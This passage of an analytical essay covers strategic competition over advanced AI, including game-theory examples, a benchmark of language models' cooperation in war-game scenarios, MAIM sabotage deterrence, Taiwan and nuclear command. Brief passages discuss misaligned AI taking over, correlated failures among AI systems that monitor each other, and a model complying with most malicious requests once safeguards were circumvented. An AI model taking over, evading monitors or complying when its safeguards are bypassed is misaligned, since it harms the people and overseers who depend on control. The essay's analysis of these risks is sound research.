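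Whether this helps depends on how many aligned systems it takes to protect people. For three systems that succeed or fail independently, the chances of safety are as follows.

| Chance that each system is aligned | One system alone | Three systems, one aligned is enough | Three systems, majority needed | Three systems, all must be aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.6** | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.22 |
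| **0.4** | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| **0.1** | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.001 |

If three systems each have an independent 60% chance of being aligned, the chance that all three are aligned is 0.6³ = 21.6% and the chance that exactly two are is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 43.2%, so the chance of an aligned majority is 64.8%. If people need a majority, extra systems help only when each one is more likely than not to be aligned. At 10%, the figure in the thought experiment, a hundred systems would almost never contain an aligned majority, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's argument works only if a small minority of aligned systems can protect people.

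The right column of the table depends on the danger. If a misaligned system tries to take over governments and companies, a majority of safe systems, or even a single strong defender, might be enough to block it. If it can release an engineered disease that nobody can contain, every system has to be safe. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein themselves warn that long wars between AI systems could kill people as bystanders. An attacker with a head start also has an advantage, because a later system has to finish its defences before the first one strikes.

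The table assumes that the systems fail independently, which is unlikely. Developers train on much of the same text with similar methods and hire each other's staff, and some train their models on answers from a competitor's model. In *AI 2027*, the two countries' systems are related because DeepCent builds on a stolen American model. The models that monitor Agent-4 are also copies of the model Agent-4 was developed from.

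Suppose there is a 50% chance that the three systems are either all aligned, with probability 0.6, or all misaligned, and a 50% chance that they are independent as before. The chance of safety falls from 0.94 to 0.77 if one aligned system is enough, and from 0.65 to 0.62 if a majority must be aligned. If all three must be aligned, it rises from 0.22 to 0.41, because aligned systems now tend to occur together. Similar training therefore makes extra systems less useful as protection, but it also makes it less likely that one misaligned system will make an otherwise aligned group unsafe.

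Shared failures are also hard to detect. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* points out that when similar agents all make the same mistake, they appear to have confirmed each other's work. Agreement among three models is much stronger evidence if their developers trained them in different ways.

Another argument for having several powers applies even if every AI system is perfectly obedient. If only one government or company controlled superintelligence, nobody could force it to give up power, whereas rivals with comparable AI could resist it. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that in the *AI 2027* ending where AI stays aligned, power rests with a group too divided to be a dictatorship.

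Rivalry between states is a limited check on power because it may not protect people from their own governments. Three states with equally good AI might be unable to conquer one another while each used automated police to rule its own people without their consent. Preventing this would require dividing power within each country too, among its courts, companies and elected officials. But giving more groups advanced AI also raises the risk that one of them will misuse it. If ten holders each had an independent 5% chance of using it for mass murder, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 40%.

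### How current models play these games

Leaders in a race may ask AI whether to speed up or hold back, so its advice matters. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put five language models in charge of imaginary countries in a war game. All five tended to escalate, often through arms races, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. Those models were much less capable than today's, and later work has tested more situations.

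*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 1,535 short scenarios, each describing a dangerous situation structured as a simple two-player game. In one, a defence minister chooses between limiting autonomous weapons and rushing to deploy them, while a rival makes the same choice. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended rushing, and Claude Opus 4.5 recommended the limit. Each model played both sides, and the study counted how often the two choices produced the best combined result.

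They used six games, including the prisoner's dilemma, the assurance game (which they call Stag Hunt) and Chicken, in which each side wants the other to back down but both do worst if neither does. For some of the models, the table gives the percentage of cases in which they reached the best total result.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game | Chicken | All six games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
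| **Claude 4.5 Opus** | 98 | 70 | 92 | 87 |
| **GPT-5.2** | 59 | 31 | 91 | 63 |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 9 | 31 | 79 | 46 |
| **DeepSeek V3.2** | 8 | 26 | 87 | 46 |
| **Grok 4.1 Fast** | 2 | 20 | 54 | 35 |
| **Average of all 15** | 47 | 57 | 77 | 61 |

The models differed greatly in the prisoner's dilemma, the game closest to an arms race, so a government's policy might depend on whose model it consulted. More capable models were not reliably more cooperative. Cooperation in the assurance game requires only trust, so it is discouraging that average cooperation was just 10 points higher there than in the prisoner's dilemma. Turning a race into an assurance game would not end it if both sides' advisers chose the safe option of racing.

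Cooperation also depended on the wording. When the scenarios gave the payoffs in numbers, the share of best results in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken fell by an average of 10.6 percentage points. When Cobben and colleagues removed the story and showed only the numbers, the models defected in about 91% of prisoner's dilemmas. An AI adviser that seems cooperative in conversation could therefore become competitive when an analyst gives it a payoff table.

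Testing models against copies of themselves makes the results look too good. When different models played each other, they reached the best result 6 percentage points less often, and the most cooperative models suffered most of the losses. This resembles Critch's market, because a state with a restrained adviser could fall behind one whose adviser always recommends racing.

The models made single decisions in written scenarios, whereas real rivals can watch each other and respond. GPT-5.1 both wrote and screened the scenarios. People checked only 30 of them, though they usually agreed on which game each one described. The models rarely showed signs of realising they were being tested. Developers have since released stronger models, and we can't tell from the results how those would choose.

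Cobben and colleagues also tested ways to improve the outcome with six of the models. The most effective was a trusted mediator that privately recommended a move to each side, which raised the share of best results by 31 percentage points. Binding contracts raised it by only 3. In Chicken, contracts increased the share of games in which neither side gave way from 6% to 38%, as models that learned the other side would back down often pressed ahead. Exchanging messages beforehand increased it to 26%. The models were simply told that the mediator was trustworthy, but rival governments would have to find one they both trusted.

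## Could fear of falling behind lead to sabotage or war?

Fear of falling behind could lead to sabotage or war if leaders believed that a rival was about to gain a large, lasting advantage and that they could still prevent it. Open war between the United States and China over AI looks unlikely, mainly because both have nuclear weapons. Covert sabotage is more plausible because it is less risky for the attacker, and the victim may not be able to prove who did it. The AI race could also make a war over Taiwan more likely.

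### Why a generous promise may not prevent war

War destroys things that both sides value, so in principle there is usually a peaceful deal that both would prefer. In his 1995 article "Rationalist Explanations for War", the political scientist James Fearon gave the commitment problem as one reason states sometimes fail to reach such a deal. A state that is growing stronger can promise to treat its rival well later, but nobody can hold it to that promise once it is strong. The rival may therefore launch a preventive attack now because it expects to be weaker later.

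Suppose two countries are dividing something worth 1 in each of ten periods. If they fight, the winner takes everything that remains, and each country loses c from the war. One country is declining, and would win with probability 0.5 now but only 0.1 after the first period.

If it fights now, it can expect 0.5 × 10 − c = 5 − c.

If it keeps the peace, it can get at most 1 in the first period, when its rival might concede everything. From then on, the rival could fight for the remaining 9 and expect 8.1 − c, so it will not settle for less. That leaves the declining country at most 0.9 + c, and peace is worth at most 1.9 + c in total. War is the better choice if

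5 − c > 1.9 + c, which simplifies to c < 1.55.

With c = 1, fighting now gives each country 4, while an equal split of all ten periods would give each 5, so both would prefer the split. But after the first period, the rival could get 7.1 by fighting and only 4.5 by keeping to the split. The declining country foresees this and expects at most 2.9 from peace, so it attacks now, when fighting gives it 4.

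Robert Powell, another political scientist, showed that this kind of commitment problem depends on large and rapid shifts in power. Suppose the declining country's chance of winning fell by five percentage points each period, from 50% in the first to 5% in the last. It would end up even weaker than before, yet it would never gain by attacking, even if war cost nothing. Each period of waiting would reduce what it could win by fighting by at most 0.95, and its rival could make up for that by conceding most of the 1 unit of benefits at stake in that period. A slow rise in AI capabilities leaves time for such bargains, but an intelligence explosion might not.

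A leading country could try to limit what it can do with its AI. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney suggests that the United States could write into its AI's basic rules that the AI must not help overthrow foreign governments and must block any new AI that lacks the same rule. Delaney doubts that the United States would give up so much freedom. China would also need to know that the United States had no other system without the rule. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might help countries make binding commitments, but that help would come too late for a country deciding whether to attack before AGI exists.

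### What nuclear weapons change

The threat of nuclear retaliation makes an attack more dangerous for the attacker. It also protects a country that later falls behind, because the stronger country would still fear a war and so concede more.

Suppose an ordinary war does 1 unit of damage to each country, and a war that turns nuclear does an extra 10, equal to the value of everything they are dividing. If the chance of escalation is n, the expected damage to each country is 1 + 10n. The declining country attacks only if this is below 1.55, so n must be below 5.5%.

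Now suppose the declining country expects its rival's AI to neutralize its nuclear deterrent after the first period. The rival could then fight at the ordinary cost of 1 and would concede less, so the declining country would accept twice the risk.

| Extra cost of nuclear war to each country | Highest risk it accepts if its deterrent will last | Highest risk it accepts if its deterrent will fail |
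|---|---|---|
| **10** | 5.5% | 11% |
| **100** | 0.55% | 1.1% |

The numbers are invented, but they show why leaders' beliefs about deterrence matter so much. Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more can outbid the stronger one. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with the United States', but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. A government that shares this view of deterrence has less reason to panic if a rival gets to AGI first.

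Fearon thinks a planned nuclear first strike is unlikely even if AI makes one look more promising. The greater risk is an intense crisis in which each side fears the other is about to strike.

### When would a state attack?

RAND researchers have studied this question in most detail. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, considered three scenarios and concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, quotes the four variables in a later version of the study:

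- the kind of shift in power that leaders expect
- how well an attack would work
- how much it would cost
- whether leaders think that conflict with the rival is inevitable.

Leaders who believe war is inevitable compare fighting now with fighting later, rather than with peace. In the ten-period example, war now is worth 5 − c and war after the first period is worth 1.9 − c. The losses from war, c, are the same in both cases, so war now is better by 3.1 however large they are. Leaders who convince themselves that war is certain therefore lose one of the main reasons to avoid it.

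Burdette and Demelash also found that a state is relatively more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The country without AGI has more to fear, but the leader also expects to lose if its rival catches up. Suppose the leader's chance of winning a war would fall from 90% to 50% after the first period. War now is worth 9 − c and peace at most 5.5 + c, so the leader attacks if c is below 1.75, a slightly higher limit than the declining country's 1.55. A state that already had AGI would also know much better what the technology could do, and might expect a less damaging war. Still, the United States did not attack the Soviet Union while it alone had the atomic bomb.

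In the version of the argument that Clark quotes, the danger is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first mover's advantage to last. Clark points out that telling leaders how powerful AI could become is the natural way to make them take it seriously, but could also make them readier to attack. Exercises at RAND also suggest this. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report in *Infinite Potential* that participants who thought AGI would give its first owner an advantage recommended a more aggressive American response, one that would have to bypass the government's usual procedures. However, the participants did not have to live with the results of their advice, as real leaders would.

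Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, turn this into an argument against racing. People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. But if that is true and other governments know it, they have a reason to attack the American project before it succeeds. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways around this:

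- Rivals do not understand what superintelligence would mean. But then they would not be racing to build it either.
- The project stays secret, which is unlikely given its size.
- Rivals think they can win the race themselves. But then the race is close, and the United States could lose it.

The argument is strong against anyone who is certain of a decisive advantage, but weaker against someone who thinks one is only possible, because a rival might not risk war over a possibility.

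In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, suggests that Chinese leaders might prefer to let American companies go first, copy what works and count on making better use of it. An attack would then destroy research they hoped to learn from, so spying would serve them better. China's emphasis on applying AI throughout its economy fits this strategy.

### A threat of sabotage to keep the peace

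In January 2025 Alexandr Wang urged President Trump to win "the AI War". Two months later he co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which argued that a great power would sabotage a rival's project rather than let that rival build superintelligence alone, and that the expectation of sabotage would deter the rival from trying. The paper called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

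Under mutual assured destruction, each side refrains from attacking because the other could still retaliate, whereas under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), states act before any attack to stop a rival from becoming too strong to resist. MAIM directly addresses the commitment problem, because if no state can reach superintelligence alone, nobody has to trust a promise about how a superintelligent state will behave.

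Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, present MAIM partly as a prediction, since they expect states to threaten sabotage anyway, and partly as a way to make those threats less dangerous. For that, several conditions have to hold:

- Each side can see enough of the other's AI work to recognise a dangerous project.
- Each can disrupt the other's projects, and does not protect its own so heavily that it seems to be preparing a bid for dominance.
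- Both know roughly what would provoke sabotage. The main example is "intelligence recursion", in which AI does AI research with no people involved.
- Responses begin with mild measures and become more severe step by step, so that the other side has time to stop.

Whether sabotage is worth the risk depends on how likely it is to work and how likely it is to start a war. In the earlier example with c = 1, an equal split gives each country 5, and the declining country gets at most 2.9 if its rival pulls ahead. Stopping the rival is therefore worth at least 2.1 to the declining country. Suppose sabotage has a 5% chance of starting a war in which the saboteur would lose 20, an expected loss of 1. Using the minimum value of 2.1, sabotage is worth trying if it has a 60% chance of working, since the expected gain is 1.26, but not if it has a 40% chance, since the expected gain is then 0.84.

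### Objections to the plan

Critics doubt that governments could see what their rivals were doing. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr reviewed the plan for RAND in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). Mazarr repeats their main warning in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, that each side would watch the other so anxiously that the outcome could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor information makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their plan, and gives governments a reason to accept inspections. That is a fair point, but a government that has publicly threatened early sabotage will find it harder to wait for better evidence.

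Doubt about whether a rival will pull ahead should make a careful government less willing to act. If the loss from war (c) is 1, the declining country gets 4 from war, 5 from an equal peace and at most 2.9 if its rival pulls ahead. It should attack only if it thinks the rival has at least a 48% chance of pulling ahead. If c is 1.5, that threshold rises to about 94%.

The next objection concerns the red line, the point at which sabotage would begin. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that an intelligence recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months or years, and that inspections would let states agree on earlier red lines. They add that a vague threat can still deter. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear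 response, yet nobody has taken down its power grid with a cyberattack.

Delaney notes that a leader could also approach the line in steps too small to provoke anyone. Recent experience supports this worry. The share of research tasks lasting two to four hours that OpenAI's agents could complete without help doubled between March and October 2026, but AI research did not become automatic on any single day. A foreign government would have had to choose an arbitrary point in a continuous process, using data that the company published only afterwards.

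RAND's reviewers also doubt that sabotage would work. They argue that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think the most advanced projects are much easier to disrupt, because they depend on enormous data centres and a fragile supply of chips, and would take a lot of time and effort to protect. The two arguments partly concern different goals. Delaying one project by a few months is easier than crippling a whole industry, but a short delay may only postpone the crisis.

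The threat of sabotage might not deter states from racing, even if sabotage usually works. A state that holds back gives up superintelligence, and so does a state that races and has its project wrecked, so it may as well try. Suppose holding back is worth 5, winning the race 8, and a failed race 4.8 because of the wasted money. If sabotage works 90% of the time, racing is worth 0.9 × 4.8 + 0.1 × 8 = 5.12, so the state still races. The threat would deter it only if a failed race left it more than about 0.33 worse off than holding back, rather than 0.2. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the plan can be useful without stopping a determined state, because protecting its projects would slow that state down and its refusal to negotiate would reveal what it wanted.

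Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney objected that retaliation would be unreliable and that a victim might not know who had attacked. Those would be serious flaws in a system of punishment, but Hendrycks and Khoja point out that MAIM is meant to stop a project, and sabotage can do that even if nobody knows who was responsible. Because sabotage can be anonymous, though, a company whose training run fails because of an ordinary fault might blame a foreign power, and its government might respond to an attack that never happened.

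The most serious objection is that sabotage could escalate into war. RAND's reviewers called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say this confuses self-defence with aggression, because the state seeking total dominance is the aggressor. But whether the threat leads to war depends on how the victim sees it. Many data centres serve banks, hospitals and armed forces as well as AI companies, so an attack meant as a limited warning could look like the start of a larger one. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves expect that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models.

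Open strikes on another country's civilian AI projects are still far outside normal behaviour between great powers, though cyberattacks are not. The norm against open strikes may be weakening. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. But Iran was already at war with the United States, and the data centres were not on the territory of a nuclear power.

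Delaney has since estimated how likely the plan is to describe what will happen, starting with a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, Delaney gives a 60% chance that Chinese sabotage would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about 25%, or 15% if each estimate were ten points lower and 39% if each were ten points higher. The original figures also imply a 17% chance that China would sabotage American AI and the United States would refuse to back down, which is high for a situation that could lead to war between two nuclear powers.

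### Should data centres be exposed or protected?

MAIM's supporters want states to leave their AI projects somewhat exposed, so that no rival fears a secret dash to superintelligence. The RAND study that Clark quotes recommends the opposite, "dispersed, hardened, and redundant data centers" that would make an attack less tempting. Which advice is better depends on whether conflict is more likely to start from fear that a rival will break away or from hope that an attack on it will succeed.

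Poorly defended AGI projects are easier for governments to sabotage and for criminals and foreign spies to steal from. But protecting a project can create a security dilemma, because a rival may see a heavily defended data centre as the start of a bid for dominance. The rival would then have a reason to strike before the defences are finished.

Threats to retaliate in kind may not protect the leading state from sabotage. Mueller notes that a state losing the race might gladly lose its own AI programme if that also destroyed the leader's. To deter such a state, the leader would have to threaten something worse, such as military action, but the losing state might not believe that the leader would go to war over a small or deniable attack.

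Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI. The United States would also improve its intelligence gathering, avoid falling far behind and make its society more resilient. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise put avoiding disaster ahead of winning the race or slowing it. Mazarr's case depends on superintelligence arriving through many small steps, in some fields long before others, so that no single moment threatens a country with total defeat. If so, this resembles the version of the ten-period example in which power shifts slowly and attacking is never worthwhile. If AI research accelerates sharply, the temptation to break a promise not to attack will be strongest when keeping it matters most.

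### Taiwan

Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, mainly through the company TSMC. China claims the island as its territory, and the United States sells it weapons without saying whether it would fight to defend it. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war.

The race makes Taiwan more valuable to both sides. American developers depend on its factories for most of their best chips, while export controls already keep many of those chips from China. A blockade or war that closed the factories would therefore hurt the leader's AI industry more than the follower's. In Fearon's auction, both sides would bid higher, and the risk of nuclear war rises the more they care about the stakes.

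China's possible gains are limited. The factories depend on foreign machines, materials and engineers, so China could not keep them running just by capturing them. TSMC also makes some advanced chips in Arizona. Most importantly, the chips that American companies already own would keep working. If a developer's computing power would otherwise have grown 3.75-fold in a year, the rate Genewein and colleagues estimate for the field, a year without new chips would leave it with about 27% of the computing power it had expected, but no less than it started with. The interruption would have to be long for China to close a large gap, and the damage to world trade would hurt China throughout.

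A war over Taiwan that began for reasons unrelated to AI could also lead to attacks on AI projects. Mueller points out that either side might attack the other's AI industry to weaken its economy or force it to negotiate. Delaney adds that attacks on AI sites in the United States would seem less outlandish if the country were already fighting China. Protecting AI projects from sabotage therefore depends partly on keeping the peace in the Taiwan Strait.

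### AI and nuclear command

In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and human control of military decisions came up again in the Shenzhen talks. Rendall and colleagues are less sure that every nuclear power would keep to such a rule. They think automation might appeal most to a weaker state that is losing ground. If such a state feared that a rival's AI could kill its leaders or cut their communications, it might arrange for its weapons to launch without their orders.

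The Soviet Union built something close to this. Its Perimeter system, known in the West as "Dead Hand", could pass on a launch order if a nuclear attack destroyed the leadership, although most accounts say that a duty crew still had to make the final decision. Leaders who are certain that such a system will retaliate can wait when a warning arrives instead of launching immediately. But an error in the system could start the war it was meant to deter.

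In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it to be a false alarm. A rough calculation shows why his judgement was sensible. Suppose a warning system never misses a real attack but raises a false alarm on one day in a thousand. If the chance of a real attack on any given day is one in a million, the system gives a false alarm about every three years, and only about one alarm in a thousand is real. Better AI could reduce the number of false alarms. But if it also leads officials to trust each alarm more, or gives them less time to check, the risk of retaliating against an attack that isn't happening could still rise.

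Rendall and colleagues accept that AI might make calmer decisions than frightened people do. They worry more about systems that are brilliant at some tasks and poor at others, since these might miss something a person would understand at once. An adversary could also manipulate such systems. Miles Brundage, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, describes a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides react to each other and do serious damage before anyone can intervene. The name comes from the "flash crash" of 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes, whereas the damage from an exchange of missiles could not be reversed.

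### When neither side knows who is ahead

Fearon's 1995 article gave a second explanation for why rational states go to war. Each state has private information about its own strength and a reason to exaggerate it, so both can be too confident. In the ten-period example, suppose each side thinks it has a 60% chance of winning. Each expects 6 − c from war, so a peaceful deal would have to give them at least 12 − 2c in total. Only 10 is available, so no deal can satisfy both if c is below 1.

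AI makes this kind of mistake easier, because a rival's progress is hard to see and can change the balance of power within months. Brundage warns that a state might feel it had to strike first "even with incomplete information", because it could miss its last chance if it waited for better information.

Uncertainty can also discourage an attack. Fearon notes that a country planning a complex operation cannot know whether its rival has already broken into the systems the operation depends on, and that if both sides have this worry, each has more reason to hold back. This restraint could disappear if one side thought its AI had found every weakness in its own networks while its rival's networks remained vulnerable. Its leaders might then feel ready to attack, relying on an AI's assessment even though the AI had never been tested in a war.

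## Is it safer for one side to race ahead and win?

Racing ahead could be safer if the winner had a long lead that nobody could steal, used much of that lead to work on safety, and did not abuse the power it gained. The United States has no such lead today, and President Trump treats the lead it does have as a reason not to slow down. Critics have a strong case that racing is a mistake if the rival might hold back, but their arguments are less useful to a country whose rival will race regardless.

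### The case for racing

Supporters of racing argue roughly as follows:

1. Someone will build superintelligence, and no treaty can reliably prevent it.
2. The first country to build it could gain a decisive advantage.
3. An authoritarian government with that advantage could make its rule permanent.
4. A democracy with a large lead could afford to slow down at the most dangerous stage.

They conclude that a democracy should get as far ahead as it can. The classic statement of this view is *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*.

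Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate decisive advantage. An American-led coalition that was 20 to 30 years ahead in military technology destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in about 100 hours of ground fighting. The coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. If AI made military research ten times faster, a lead of two or three years would be worth 20 to 30 years at the old pace. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and Fearon disputes that superintelligence could overcome them.

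Dictators have always needed people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse or rebel. A ruler whose robot soldiers and police always obeyed, and whose AI checked every citizen for disloyalty, would not face that risk, so the fear is that such a dictatorship could be permanent. Aschenbrenner defends democracy on the grounds that nobody knows which values are right, so people need a society in which they can discover and correct their mistakes. This defense does not assume that American values are correct.

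Aschenbrenner expects treaties to fail because cheating would bring too large an advantage. In the Cold War each superpower kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by secretly building a few more. A country that cheated on a superintelligence treaty might get a few months ahead and never lose that lead.

A lead matters for safety because a developer might have to stop for, say, six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion. A country two years ahead could do that and still be 18 months ahead, while a country two months ahead would end up four months behind unless its rival stopped too. Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States offer China a deal once it is clear that the United States will win. The United States would leave China's internal affairs alone and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept rules on safety and on the spread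 of dangerous AI.

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) made a similar case for a lead of 12 to 24 months. It added that Chinese developers take less care. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. When American government testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

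A country can lengthen its lead by speeding up or by slowing its rival down. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) count both as part of racing, but a government can do one without the other. Anthropic mainly wanted to slow China down, through tighter chip controls and measures against distillation. Four months later, Dario Amodei asked American developers to slow down as well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that refusing to build AI could hand it to authoritarian powers, "while building it too fast is reckless". In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) agreed with Trump that whoever wins AI wins. Still, the safety argument supports having a long lead, and a country that gets one by slowing its rival down does not need to speed up.

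### Would reaching AGI sooner be safer?

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps defends speed for a reason that does not depend on who wins. She argues that the most dangerous time is before AGI arrives, when governments cannot tell how far their rivals have got or what they intend. She compares it to the period from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's forces and went through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Reaching AGI sooner would leave less time for governments to misjudge each other, and AGI might then help them avoid such mistakes, for example by simulating how a rival would react to a blockade.

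Whether shortening the uncertain period makes it safer depends on where the danger comes from. Suppose the period carries a 2% chance of a disastrous crisis each year. The total risk would be 33% over 20 years and 18% over 10. But if moving twice as fast doubled the yearly chance to 4%, the total over 10 years would be 34%, so hurrying would not reduce the risk. Bostrom calls a danger that grows with time a state risk, and one that comes from making a particular transition a step risk. Racing shortens exposure to state risks, but it can make step risks worse because people have less time to prepare.

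Kreps also assumes that governments can follow each other's progress through published test results and the amount of computing power in use, but racing gives developers a reason to hide both. She put AGI 15 to 30 years away. If it is only a few years away, as many forecasters now think, racing would shorten the wait by much less. The uncertainty also wouldn't end with AGI, because governments would then start to worry about who would reach superintelligence.

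### Why the prize makes the race dangerous

Katzke and Futerman accept that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage, and argue that this creates a risk of preventive attack. They argue that it would also make losing control of the AI at least as dangerous as losing to a rival, because an AI that could defeat the army of any great power could also defeat the army of the country that built it.

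The conditions that would make a lead decisive also make loss of control more likely. A leader can dominate rivals who are a few months behind only if AI is improving extremely fast, which is also when a safety method that worked on one system is most likely to fail on the next. If progress is slower, this argument is weaker, but rivals would have time to catch up and winning would be worth less. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a country holds a decisive advantage only while it controls its AI. No country would have won if an intelligence explosion produced a system that nobody controlled.

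If China can steal American models, racing gives the United States no lasting lead, but if it can't, Katzke and Futerman argue, it has more reason to attack them. Aschenbrenner agrees that theft is a threat and wants the laboratories secured urgently. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that experts generally place AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, and they doubt that the companies could reach the highest level in a few months.

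Making AI obedient would remove only part of the danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five possible catastrophes:

- a misaligned AI takes over
- someone uses an obedient AI to seize power
- a rival starts a preventive war
- many smaller disruptions add up until society breaks down
- people gradually hand control to AI because of competition.

If each of the five risks had an independent 5% chance of happening, the chance of at least one happening would be 23%. Solving alignment completely would remove the first risk but lower the total only to 19%. Preventing the other four depends largely on laws, treaties and institutions, which are harder to speed up than software.

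Supporters of racing reply that safety researchers need powerful AI, both to study and to help with their work, so slowing AI would slow them down too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that faster development leaves less time with each generation of models. Suppose researchers would normally have three successive models for a year each, and could do 1 unit of safety work with the first, 2 with the second and 4 with the third. They would finish 7 units before the fourth model arrived. At double speed, they would have each model for six months and finish only 3.5. A developer could make up the difference by putting twice as much of its staff and computing power into safety, but a race pushes it to put less into safety.

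Much safety research also consists of tests that show when a model is too dangerous to develop further, and these are of little use to a developer that won't stop for fear of losing the race.

### Would the leader spend its lead on safety?

A country with a long lead could slow down, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States would. They note that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. The Manhattan Project also gives some reason for doubt, since it continued at full speed after Germany had dropped out of the race.

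There is some evidence on the other side. OpenAI paused its most advanced training twice in 2026 despite having close rivals, and Anthropic has promised to delay under certain conditions if it is clearly ahead. A lead therefore helps a developer that already wants to be careful, but it does not make a careless developer more cautious.

The lead may also be too short. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. He therefore considers an international agreement probably necessary (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). In May, Anthropic put the American lead at several months or more, and it hopes for 12 to 24 months. Nobody knows how much extra time safety requires. A lead of 12 months would be enough if the answer is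 six months, but even 24 months would cover only two fifths of the time needed if it is five years.

One problem with Aschenbrenner's deal is that China could no longer make the United States keep its promise not to interfere. Rendall and colleagues point out that the plan also requires the United States to reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, and then to intimidate China or disarm it without unacceptable harm. Aschenbrenner himself expects the temptation to strike first to be enormous.

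China has already reacted badly to a milder proposal. In his September essay, Amodei proposed a slowdown and asked Washington to stop selling China powerful AI chips and the equipment to make them. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that China's commerce ministry condemned the plan. This is only weak evidence of what China would do after losing, because a government may complain in public about terms that it would accept if it had no choice. But the reaction suggests that China does not see American leadership as a route to safety for everyone.

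### Who would hold the power at home?

Katzke and Futerman argue that an AI able to defeat China's army would also give its controllers a decisive advantage over everyone else in the United States. Those controllers might be one company, the head of a project or part of the security services. Perfectly obedient robot soldiers would be as useful to an American dictator as to a Chinese one. A coup normally needs many soldiers and officials to go along with it, but a handful of people with superintelligence might be enough.

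Supporters of racing can reply that a democracy would still be a safer winner. American presidents leave office, and courts, elections and a free press would obstruct one who tried to stay. These protections make an American victory safer at the start. But they work because soldiers, officials and voters can refuse to cooperate, and supporters of racing fear superintelligence because it would let a ruler govern without needing those people.

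One remedy would be an AI that refused unconstitutional orders from its operators, as a good soldier refuses illegal ones. Katzke and Futerman think designing one would take work in law and political philosophy as well as engineering. They doubt this work could be done in a race, which rewards speed and secrecy, and they are not sure any design would be compatible with democracy. Another remedy would be to share control among several democracies, so that no single government could misuse the system. That would probably slow decisions, which is a serious drawback only if the race is close.

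### What the dispute turns on

A simple calculation shows why reasonable people disagree. Suppose racing raises a country's chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.7 and the chance of catastrophe from 0.1 to 0.2. The chances of winning apply if there is no catastrophe. The country's own win is worth 1, a catastrophe 0 and its rival's win v. Then:

racing = 0.8 × (0.7 + 0.3v)

holding back = 0.9 × (0.4 + 0.6v)

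If the rival's win is worth 0.5, racing scores 0.68 and holding back 0.63, so the country should race. If it is worth 0.8, racing scores 0.75 and holding back 0.79, so the country should hold back. The two options score the same when the rival's win is worth two thirds. Changing the other numbers moves that break-even point a long way.

| Change to the example | Racing is better if the rival's win is worth less than |
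|---|---|
| **None** | 0.67 |
| **Racing raises the chance of winning only to 0.5** | 0.29 |
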